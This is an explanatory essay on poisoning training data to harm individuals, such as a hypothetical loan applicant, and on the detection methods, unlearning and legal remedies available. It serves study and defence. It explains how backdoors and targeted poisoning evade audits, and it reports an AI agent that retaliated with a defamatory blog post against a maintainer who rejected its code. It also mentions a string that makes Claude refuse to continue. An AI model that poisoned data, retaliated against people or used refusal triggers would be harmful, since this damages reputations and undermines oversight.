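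The layout of a test can affect the result as much as the names do. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing. Listing a candidate first improved that candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, at least as much as any group difference they measured in rankings. When they showed a model four copies of one profile under different names, it always ranked them equal, but it did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The agent would learn nothing from such a comparison, so it should submit the copies separately or mix them with other applications in rotating order.

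Vohra and Ravikiran also planted disparities in some rankings to check that their test could find them. The test measured a planted gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but couldn't reliably detect one of 0.10. The agent could run a similar check by training a copy of the model with a weak backdoor for an invented name.

Audits for racial bias usually average over many names, so they would miss an attack on a single name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), for example, compares 24,024 pairs of profiles with distinctively Black and white names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that changing a name can shift a hiring score without consistently favouring any group, and argues that detecting this requires comparing individual cases. A test for such an attack also has to measure the model's decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a model may link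 a surname with an elite university without later favouring that surname.

Swapping Dana's name for another wouldn't reveal the twenty invented defaulters, because their records don't contain her name. The lender could change her trade or postcode instead, but a different score might then reflect a real difference in risk.

### Comparing models before and after an update

A lender that keeps its old models can score the same applications with the models from before and after a data update. If Dana's estimated risk jumps from 10% to 18% while her file stays the same, the update caused the change. Retraining alone also moves scores a little, so the lender should first train several models on the old data from different random starts. If her score varies by less than a point among those models, an eight-point jump needs investigating. Listing everyone whose score jumped might also show that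 most of them are self-employed tilers in one postcode.

With a language model there are too many possible questions to compare every answer. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, narrow the search in two stages. They assume an attacker who has made a model insert a chosen word or sentence whenever it does one kind of task, such as writing a verse. The auditor doesn't know the task or the inserted text, but can query the model from before and after fine-tuning. For each of 141 tasks, the auditor measures how far the two models' probabilities for the next token differ, using

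½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q)

Here p and q are the two sets of probabilities, and KL is a standard measure of how much one set differs from another. The result is zero when the two sets are identical. Harmless fine-tuning also changes these probabilities, so the auditor then samples answers on the three tasks with the largest differences. The auditor reports poisoning if some phrase that the old model never used appears in at least 60% of the new model's answers to a task.

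Sun and colleagues tested this audit on 216 poisoned models, each fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. It worked across a range of settings and raised few false alarms on clean models. Stronger attacks were easier to detect, and access to the models' internal activity didn't help locate the poisoned task.

An auditor looking for attacks on people would have to replace the list of tasks with a list of names that included Dana's. The 60% threshold is also high for a false belief, since the false arson claim in the bushfire experiment appeared in only 42% of answers.

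An auditor without an earlier version of the model has less evidence to work with. Poisoned summarising models tend to depend too heavily on the opening sentences of documents, so *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) makes small changes to those sentences and checks how much the summaries get worse. A model that reacts only to Dana's name might pass that check, much as a trigger helped the Phantom Transfer attack avoid detection by direct questioning.

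### Retraining without a suspect source

A lender that keeps good records of where its data came from can retrain the model with one source left out at a time. In the crude scorer, leaving out the dishonest employee's twenty records lowers Dana's risk from 18.2% to 10%. Leaving out twenty records from an honest colleague instead, two of them defaults, raises it from 18.2% to 19%.

If the employee had spread the false records over three accounts, removing any one account's records would still leave Dana's risk at 15.5% or more, above the lender's limit. A lender that checked only whether the decision changed would clear all three accounts, so it should also compare the risk scores.

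Retraining a small credit model fifty times takes little compute, but pretraining a large language model fifty times isn't feasible because even one run takes so much.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates what would happen if a developer removed one training record, without any retraining. Suppose the developer wants to trace Dana's refusal. Let g_t be the gradient of the loss on her case with the label "will default", g_z the gradient of the loss on training record z, and n the number of records. Removing z changes the loss on her case by about

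(1/n) g_tᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how steeply that loss rises when the parameters move away from their trained values. If the result is large and positive, the model would fit "will default" less well without z, so z helped to get Dana refused.

The method works well for the crude scorer, whose only parameter is the default rate among similar borrowers. It predicts that removing one false defaulter would lower Dana's estimated risk by 0.372 percentage points, close to the true figure of 0.374. For removing all twenty, it predicts a fall of 7.4 points, while the true fall is 8.2. But the twenty genuine defaulters who resemble Dana have the same influence as the twenty invented ones. An influence function can show which records raised her estimated risk, but someone still has to find out which of them are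 false.

The formula assumes that training has reached the exact minimum of the loss, and that the loss is smooth and strictly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. It also treats the removal as a very small change. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) found that the estimates closely matched the results of retraining.

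Neural networks violate these assumptions. Many different parameter settings can fit the data equally well, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes that H may then have no inverse. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found that the estimates for neural networks often match retraining poorly. They match much more closely how the model would change if it had to fit one record worse while staying near its current parameters and predictions. The estimates may still be useful for ranking suspicious records, but they don't show whether Dana would have been approved without those records.

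Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied a related method to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million documents it had trained on. They compressed each document's gradient to 65,536 numbers and compared it with the gradient for a factual answer. To check the results, they trained the finished model for one more step on a document the method had picked, and measured how much more probable the answer became.

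Their method was the best of four at finding documents that had this effect, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding documents that stated the fact. Many influential documents only reinforced general patterns, such as common names or the usual kind of answer to a question. If a chatbot says that Dana went bankrupt, the most influential documents might include honest articles about other insolvent builders. A keyword search for her name would probably find the attacker's posts sooner.

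### Matching the words of an answer

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches trillions of training tokens for the source of a model's answer. The tool looks for the longest passages that match the answer word for word, then ranks the documents containing them by keyword relevance. An index of the training text makes the search fast.

Searching the training data for exact matches to an answer fails when the model changes the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted a match, and for passages longer than 15 tokens the true source no longer ranked first. A match also doesn't prove that a document caused the answer, since a phrase like "went bankrupt in 2019" probably appears in thousands of articles about other people.

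A model's decisions are especially hard to trace by matching its output to training text. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's answers to moral questions. Of the matching text, 86% was in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision. An answer that consists only of "reject" contains almost no text to match.

### Finding the poisoned records after an attack

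In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) started from one wrong prediction and looked for the group of records that caused it. They searched for groups because a single poisoned record often has little effect by itself. When they tried influence functions on a simple backdoor, they found less than 69% of the poisoned records, and less than 69% of the records they flagged were poisoned.

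One method for tracing a wrong prediction back to poisoned training data sorts the data into two clusters according to how each record affects the model's last layer. It then adjusts the model to approximate training without one of the clusters. If the wrong prediction is at least as strong as before, the attack didn't need that cluster, so the method discards it. It then splits the remaining records again and stops when it can't discard any more.

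Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4% of the records the tracing method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned records. The attacks included bullseye polytope and gradient matching. Tracing took between two minutes and three and a half hours.

Shan and colleagues warn that a mistake can lead to a false accusation, and mistakes matter more when poison is rare. In their simplest backdoor test, they poisoned 10% of the 50,000 training pictures, and the method wrongly flagged roughly 25 clean ones. If it wrongly flagged clean records at the same rate in the lender's data, it would flag about 55 genuine borrowers along with the twenty invented ones. The method also needs to start from a prediction that somebody knows is wrong, and the lender has no reason to think Dana's refusal was wrong.

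*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for tracing a jointly trained model's wrong prediction to the participants who caused it.

Newer work applies tracing to language models. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), researchers planted a backdoor in 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples, then tried to find those examples from a prompt that triggered it. Methods that compare parameter gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. The paper's method, which uses gradients of the model's internal activity, found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision.

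In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) had mixed results using parameter gradients to trace harmful answers back to training data. They studied models that gave harmful answers on many subjects after fine-tuning on insecure code. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples by how closely each one's gradient matched those of the harmful answers. Guessing would rank a random insecure example above a random secure one 50% of the time. The scores did so 86.5% of the time in one model, but only 60.4% in another. Processing 939,343 examples took about an hour on eight graphics processors, so the method is fast enough for large fine-tuning sets.

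Both studies searched fine-tuning data for whole categories of bad behaviour. Twenty sentences about one person in a pretraining collection might be much harder to find, and few people have the access to try.

| Method | What it requires | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Name swap | A way to submit many test cases | The organisation using the model; anyone, for a public chatbot |
| Before-and-after comparison | Both versions of the model | The developer, or a user who kept the old version |
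| Retraining without a source | Training data with provenance records | The developer |
| Influence functions and forensics | The model's parameters and all its training data | The developer |
| Text matching | Searchable training text | The developer; anyone, if the data are public |

### Retraining and unlearning

Once a developer has found the poisoned records, the surest repair is to retrain without them. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that this fails if enough unidentified poison stays in the data. In the crude scorer, the lender has to find at least nine of the twenty invented defaulters, because leaving twelve in the data is enough to get Dana refused. Retraining takes less computation if the lender uses 51 voting models, because removing twenty records means retraining at most twenty of the models.

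Unlearning is meant to get the same result by adjusting the existing model. One approach continues training on the remaining clean data. Another, gradient ascent, reverses the usual update, changing the parameters to raise the loss on the poisoned records.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and a 355-million-parameter language model that classified film reviews. The conditions were generous, as each method was given the complete list of poisoned records and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. No method matched retraining against every kind of attack.

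Methods that repaired general damage often failed against targeted attacks. With 1,250 poisoned pictures among 50,000, an indiscriminate attack cut an image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Continued training on clean data raised it to 86.7%, while retraining reached 89.2%. But continued training did little or nothing against gradient matching, an attack aimed at chosen pictures. Gradient ascent removed some of the targeted effect but reduced accuracy by well over ten points. A lender could see its model's accuracy recover and wrongly conclude that Dana's case was fixed too.

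Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they checked on simpler linear models. Poisoned records move the parameters further than the same number of ordinary records, so undoing their effect takes more training. They also move the parameters in directions that training on clean data barely affects. Most of the methods appeared to have erased the records when checked with a standard membership inference test, but a more sensitive test still found traces. A developer who offers only the standard test as proof of deletion may be mistaken.

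Later methods do better against backdoors but can reduce the model's accuracy. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) works without the original training data and subtracts a change in the parameters associated with the poison. On CIFAR-10, it cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to about 2% at poison rates of 2%, 10% and 20%, but accuracy fell by 5 to 18 points. In the same tests, Schoepf and Foster's method worked almost perfectly at a poison rate of 2%, but at 10% it left the model only 18.2% accurate.

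*DUP* (2025) detects suspicious examples and then trains a language model to forget them. It reports success against several kinds of backdoor, including attacks designed to evade it. *MUBox* (2025) found that unlearning results vary widely by type of attack, even when the developer knows which records are poisoned. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods get worse quickly when the developer has identified less than 80% of the poison (16 of the twenty records against Dana). Success at removing backdoors doesn't show whether unlearning can repair a decision about one person whose application contains no trigger.

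### Editing a fact or blocking a name

A developer can also try to change one fact inside a language model. A common method treats part of the model, a matrix of weights W, as a lookup table. The words "Dana Orlic" produce a vector k, and the matrix turns it into another vector, Wk, which influences what the model writes next. To make k lead to a new vector v, the developer adds

(v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

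to W. The matrix C summarises the vectors that ordinary text produces, and including it keeps the change from disturbing them much.

This needs no retraining, but it changes only one association. In the capitals experiment, correcting a fact didn't always correct the decisions that depended on it. The developer also has to know about the false claim and have something true to replace it with, which may be difficult when the claim is about a tiler and almost nothing about him or her is public.

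Blocking a name is much cruder. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT ended conversations with an error message when it was about to write certain names, including David Mayer and Brian Hood. An article in the AI Incident Database attributes this to a fixed filter on the chatbot's output. TechSpot reports that OpenAI added the filter for Hood, an Australian mayor, after ChatGPT had made false claims about him. The model made those claims without being poisoned, but a developer could use the same filter against planted claims.

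The filter couldn't distinguish between people with the same name. 404 Media noted that it was unclear which David Mayer had prompted the block. Users suspected an heir to the Rothschild fortune, while Deccan Herald discussed a dead professor of that name. OpenAI later unblocked "David Mayer", but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that other names still caused errors.

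The block also left the model unchanged. Willison (2024) observed that it affected only OpenAI's consumer apps, not the service through which other companies use its models. A letting agent's screening program built on that service could still mark Dana down for a bankruptcy that never happened. If the agent used the consumer app instead, a block on her name could stop the app from summarising her application, the same result an attacker would get by training the model to refuse.

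## Reported cases and legal remedies

None of the best-known disputes over false AI claims about people shows that poisoned training data caused an adverse decision about an identified person. Such a case may still have gone unnoticed, because only the attacker would see enough to recognise it. Dana Orlic would know that the lender had refused her, but not about the twenty invented defaulters. The lender would see an ordinary score. The developer could find the false records, but would have little reason to look unless the model's accuracy fell, and if it did find them, it might repair the model without telling anyone. The public poisoning campaigns of 2026 are easy to recognise only because their members advertise them.

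### An AI agent's attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its own over the internet. The agent responded with a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh disputes this. The project requires human involvement in new code, and he had set that task aside for beginners.

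In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to the agent's post. He also worried about employers, and PC Gamer quotes him asking what would happen when "HR at my next job asks ChatGPT to review my application" and the chatbot finds the post.

Nobody has shown that this happened, and a chatbot finding the post through a live search wouldn't be training data poisoning. There is also no evidence that a developer has trained a model on the post, or that anyone wrote it to influence later models. It looks more like an attempt to get the code accepted by embarrassing the person who refused it.

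Still, the text that future models learn from could easily end up one-sided. Shambaugh's blog blocked AI systems from copying it, and he couldn't work out how to turn the block off. A crawler that respected the block would miss his reply but could still collect the accusations from the agent's own site. The news site Ars Technica published an article with quotations he never wrote, and he suspects that an AI tool invented them when the block kept it from opening his page. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that the quotations were AI fabrications.

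Shambaugh also asked several chatbots to research the affair, and they often ended the conversation. Two readers suggested in the comments that people had covered the agent's pages with a string of characters that makes Claude refuse to continue. If they are right, strangers could post that string on pages about someone and stop a recruiter's chatbot from finishing a report on that person.

### Starbuck v. Google

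Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, is suing Google for defamation over 22 answers its AI products gave between August and October 2025. He says they falsely accused him of serious crimes and other misconduct, and Google doesn't contend that the accusations were true. His complaint alleges a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. If that were true, the developer would have turned its own models against him, as a data poisoner does from outside the company.

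The evidence for the bias is an answer from the chatbot. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) let the case go forward on 24 July 2026 without deciding whether any of this was true. At that stage, a Delaware court must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and ask whether the claim could possibly succeed. She would not rule out that the chatbot could examine its own design and had described it accurately, though she called this theory "sensational".

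The chatbot's answer is very weak evidence. A language model produces probable text about itself as it does about anyone else, and the wording of a question can prompt a confession. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* quotes another Gemini answer, which attributes to the model a "specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about Starbuck. It is hard to rely on both that answer and the one about bias. Google objected similarly to the chatbot's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, but the judge accepted that figure too as possible for now.

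Google's public response does not account for the 22 answers in the lawsuit. A spokesperson said that most of the allegations concerned errors by Bard, an older chatbot, and that the company had addressed those errors in 2023. The answers all date from 2025, after Google had merged Bard into Gemini.

Better evidence may come out in discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant documents. Fine-tuning data or records of changes to the model could show whether anyone singled Starbuck out. So far he hasn't alleged that an outsider poisoned the data, and the ruling doesn't mention any employer or lender who acted on the answers. Two people approached him about false claims they had seen, and the judge found his account of emotional distress was enough for the damages part of the claim.

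Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a false claim by its chatbot and later dropped the case. According to ABA Journal, the two sides had settled.

### False summaries in search results

*Keene v. Google* is about AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. James Keene, an author and former FBI informant, alleges that four Overviews made false statements about him in May and June 2025. Three said he was serving a life sentence and cited a Wikipedia page that didn't say so. On 14 September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let the claim proceed on those three, according to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), which quotes the ruling at length.

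Nothing in the quoted ruling suggests poisoning. A false edit to Wikipedia could in principle have caused the summaries and then been removed, but Wikipedia's public edit history would normally show it, whereas a chatbot's answer from memory leaves no such record. The people who saw the statements were Keene's relatives, friends and acquaintances, so this case also lacks an adverse decision.

Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a report from a small site that follows the court record, describes an amended complaint of 14 October. In it, Keene alleges that Google was still publishing false summaries in late September 2026, more than a year after he first complained to the company. Google had not yet answered.

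### Claims against the poisoner

Dana's legal claims against the attacker depend on what the attacker wrote. A web page falsely stating that she went bankrupt can be defamatory even if no model trains on it. Under Delaware law, as Adams sets out, she would need to show that the statement was defamatory, reached a third party, referred to her, would be understood by the third party as defamatory, and injured her.

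The twenty records of invented defaulters don't refer to her, so defamation law probably doesn't cover them, even though they are the reason she didn't get the loan.

Laws against computer misuse fit them better. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to do something unauthorised to a computer with intent to impair the reliability of data. An employee who enters fictitious borrowers to spoil a scoring model may well commit this offence. US federal law also covers intentional, unauthorised damage to the integrity of data. But these laws mainly protect the computer's owner. The lender could complain to the police, but Dana would have trouble getting compensation. The laws are also hard to apply to someone who posts lies through an open comment form, since the website's owner invited the public to use it.

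She would also have to identify the attacker. Shambaugh reconstructed MJ Rathbun's activity and found that the agent had worked for 59 hours without a long break, publishing its attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting on its own, though Willison noted that an operator could easily have directed it while appearing uninvolved. The reconstruction didn't identify the operator, who later contacted Shambaugh anonymously. Shambaugh has called for rules that would make agents traceable to the people responsible for them.

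Dana may also run out of time to sue, because defamation claims often expire between one and three years after publication. A false page could sit on the web that long before a developer trains a model on it and a landlord asks that model about Dana.

### Defamation claims against the company

The company behind the model is easier to find. In the United States, how much fault Dana must prove depends partly on whether she is a public figure. Starbuck must prove "actual malice", meaning the responsible people at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. A private person can often succeed by proving negligence, as in Tennessee.

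Even negligence can be hard to prove. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone explains that Walters produced no testimony, documents or expert report showing that OpenAI had been careless. The journalist who received the answer had doubted it from the start and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false. OpenAI had also warned users extensively about errors.

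A poisoning victim might have more evidence that the developer failed to take reasonable care. If the developer trained on open comment sections without filtering the comments, an expert could compare that with the official guidance on data security. The guidance is voluntary, though, and a court might decide that a developer deceived by a skilled attacker had taken reasonable care.

Complaining to the company could weaken that defence. Starbuck sent two letters to Google's legal department before any of the 22 answers appeared, and Adams accepted that the letters might help to prove actual malice. Their contents aren't in the record, so the judge could say only that they might have identified the same false claims. Dana would do better to quote the exact sentence, give its date and the question that produced it, and keep a copy.

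Warnings to users may not protect the company either. The judge in Keene's case distinguished a journalist who asks a chatbot to summarise a document from someone who types a name into a search engine and expects facts. A landlord who asks a chatbot about Dana falls somewhere between the two. The judge, as quoted in Reason, also rejected the idea that a link to an accurate source cancels a false summary, since many readers would have no reason to follow it.

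A German court went further in a case about two Munich publishers, which Google's summaries had wrongly linked to scams after mixing them up with other companies. Moody (2026), in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, reports that the court issued a temporary injunction and treated the summary as Google's own content, not as a list of other people's pages. That reasoning would help Dana, because she could get a false statement stopped without finding out how the model came to make it. The ruling is preliminary, and MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported in June that Google was contesting it.

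In both the German case and Keene's, the linked pages didn't contain the false claims. In a poisoning attack, by contrast, a third party writes the false claims. In the United States, a law called Section 230 usually protects websites from liability for what other people post. Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, say that it doesn't cover text an AI generates. A developer whose model repeated a poisoned page word for word might still argue that someone else supplied the statement.

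Defamation law is less useful against a scoring model. An 18% risk of default is an estimate based on people like Dana, and she would have difficulty showing that it is a false statement of fact. If the lender runs the model itself, the score may also never leave the company.

### Data protection rights in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. Dana can ask for a copy of the data they hold about her, have errors corrected and, in some circumstances, have the data erased. Organisations normally have a month to respond. She doesn't have to show that anyone acted maliciously or published anything.

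These rights work well when a tenant-screening company's file wrongly records a bankruptcy, but they do little about the twenty invented defaulters, because those records aren't about Dana. Her own file correctly lists her income, trade and debts, so there is nothing in it to correct. She could argue that the score itself is inaccurate personal data, but the lender could reply that the score is only an estimate and that the model calculated it correctly.

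A company may accept that a statement from its language model is false and still have difficulty removing it, because editing facts and blocking names both have limits.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Where the law allows such a decision, for instance because a contract requires it, the person can usually ask for human review, give their point of view and contest the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. So a credit agency can't necessarily avoid the rule by leaving the final decision to a bank.

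In 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated process used their data to reach a result. Dana might learn from such an explanation that her trade had counted heavily against her, and she could then question that. But a reviewer who saw only her file and the explanation could reasonably conclude that tilers are risky borrowers. The reviewer would also have to examine the past borrowers' records.

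Dana can also ask an organisation where it got any personal data about her that it didn't collect from her. The organisation has to give her any "available" information about the source, so a developer that kept no records of where its data came from may have nothing to tell her.

Dana could get compensation if a breach of the GDPR caused her damage. After hackers stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held in 2023 that the organisation holding the data has to prove its security was adequate, and that a criminal's involvement doesn't automatically excuse it. A lender with careless access controls might face the same argument. Dana would still have to prove that the breach caused the damage, and it is unclear how far the ruling extends to false records about people who don't exist.

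### What the EU AI Act requires so far

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, deals with poisoning directly. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on their training data. Article 10 requires data to be relevant and, as far as possible, free of errors, and requires providers to manage information about where the data came from. The high-risk list includes credit scoring and hiring but not private letting, so a letting agent's ranking tool may fall outside these duties unless it also assesses creditworthiness.

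As of December 2026, neither article applies. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act a few weeks earlier, partly because the technical standards were late. The table combines the dates in *Article 113* of the amended Act with a summary by the law firm VdA.

| Systems covered | Main duties that bear on poisoning | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
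| General-purpose models | Technical documentation and a public summary of training content | 2 August 2025 |
| General-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Adversarial testing and cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring | Data quality and resistance to poisoning | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as some medical devices | Data quality and resistance to poisoning | 2 August 2028 |

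The rules for general-purpose models are therefore the only ones in the table that Dana could cite now, and she wouldn't learn much from them. A summary of training content describes large sources, so it wouldn't reveal a comment about her under an article on bathroom tiles.

It is less clear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act takes effect. Its part of the Act generally applies from August 2026, but the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk start later. A lender could plausibly refuse a request for an explanation until December 2027.

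Once the high-risk rules apply, Dana will be able to complain to a regulator, which can investigate and impose penalties. The Act gives her no right to compensation, but it may help her indirectly, since a provider that has to document its data will have records that a court can order it to produce.

### Proving that the poison caused the refusal

Suppose Dana sues over her refusal and an investigation finds the twenty false records. She still has to prove that they made the difference. In English and American civil courts, she usually has to show that this is more likely than not. If p₀ is the chance that a clean model would have refused her and p₁ is the chance that the poisoned one does, the share of refusals due to the poison is

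1 − p₀/p₁

provided that the poison never turns a refusal into an approval. The share exceeds 50% only if the poison more than doubles her chance of refusal. Courts have sometimes used a similar doubling test when someone blames an illness on a toxic substance.

In the earlier name test, the model rejected 40% of applications under Dana's name and 20% under other names, so the formula gives exactly 50%. This falls just short of the threshold, even though the gap was very unlikely to be due to chance. If a clean model would have refused her at least half the time, she could never meet the threshold, even if the poisoned model always refused her. A borderline applicant, who may be especially easy to attack, could therefore also have the weakest case.

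With the crude scorer and complete provenance records, the proof is simple, because the lender can leave out the twenty false defaulters and see that Dana would have got the loan. Without those records, nobody can be sure which defaulters to leave out, and tracing methods may not separate the invented ones from the genuine ones. The lender could then say that its local borrowers had a bad year, and Dana could not refute that.

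A case with several attackers would be more complicated. Suppose two people who have never met each add twelve false defaulters. Either set alone raises Dana's risk to 32 out of 212, or just over 15%, which is enough for a refusal. Each attacker can then truthfully say that the lender would have refused her anyway. Courts in many countries hold both attackers responsible in such cases, but they need to know which records each attacker supplied.

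The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, eases the burden of proof for claimants. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a defect caused the harm, a court can presume that it did, provided the claimant has shown that this is likely. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It might help a patient injured by a poisoned dosing model, but a refused loan alone wouldn't qualify, because the directive covers harm such as injury and property damage.

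Routine retraining can also destroy evidence. If the lender overwrites its model every month, the version it used to refuse Dana a loan may be gone before she finds a lawyer. She should immediately ask the lender, in writing, to keep that version, its training data and the logs showing who supplied each record.
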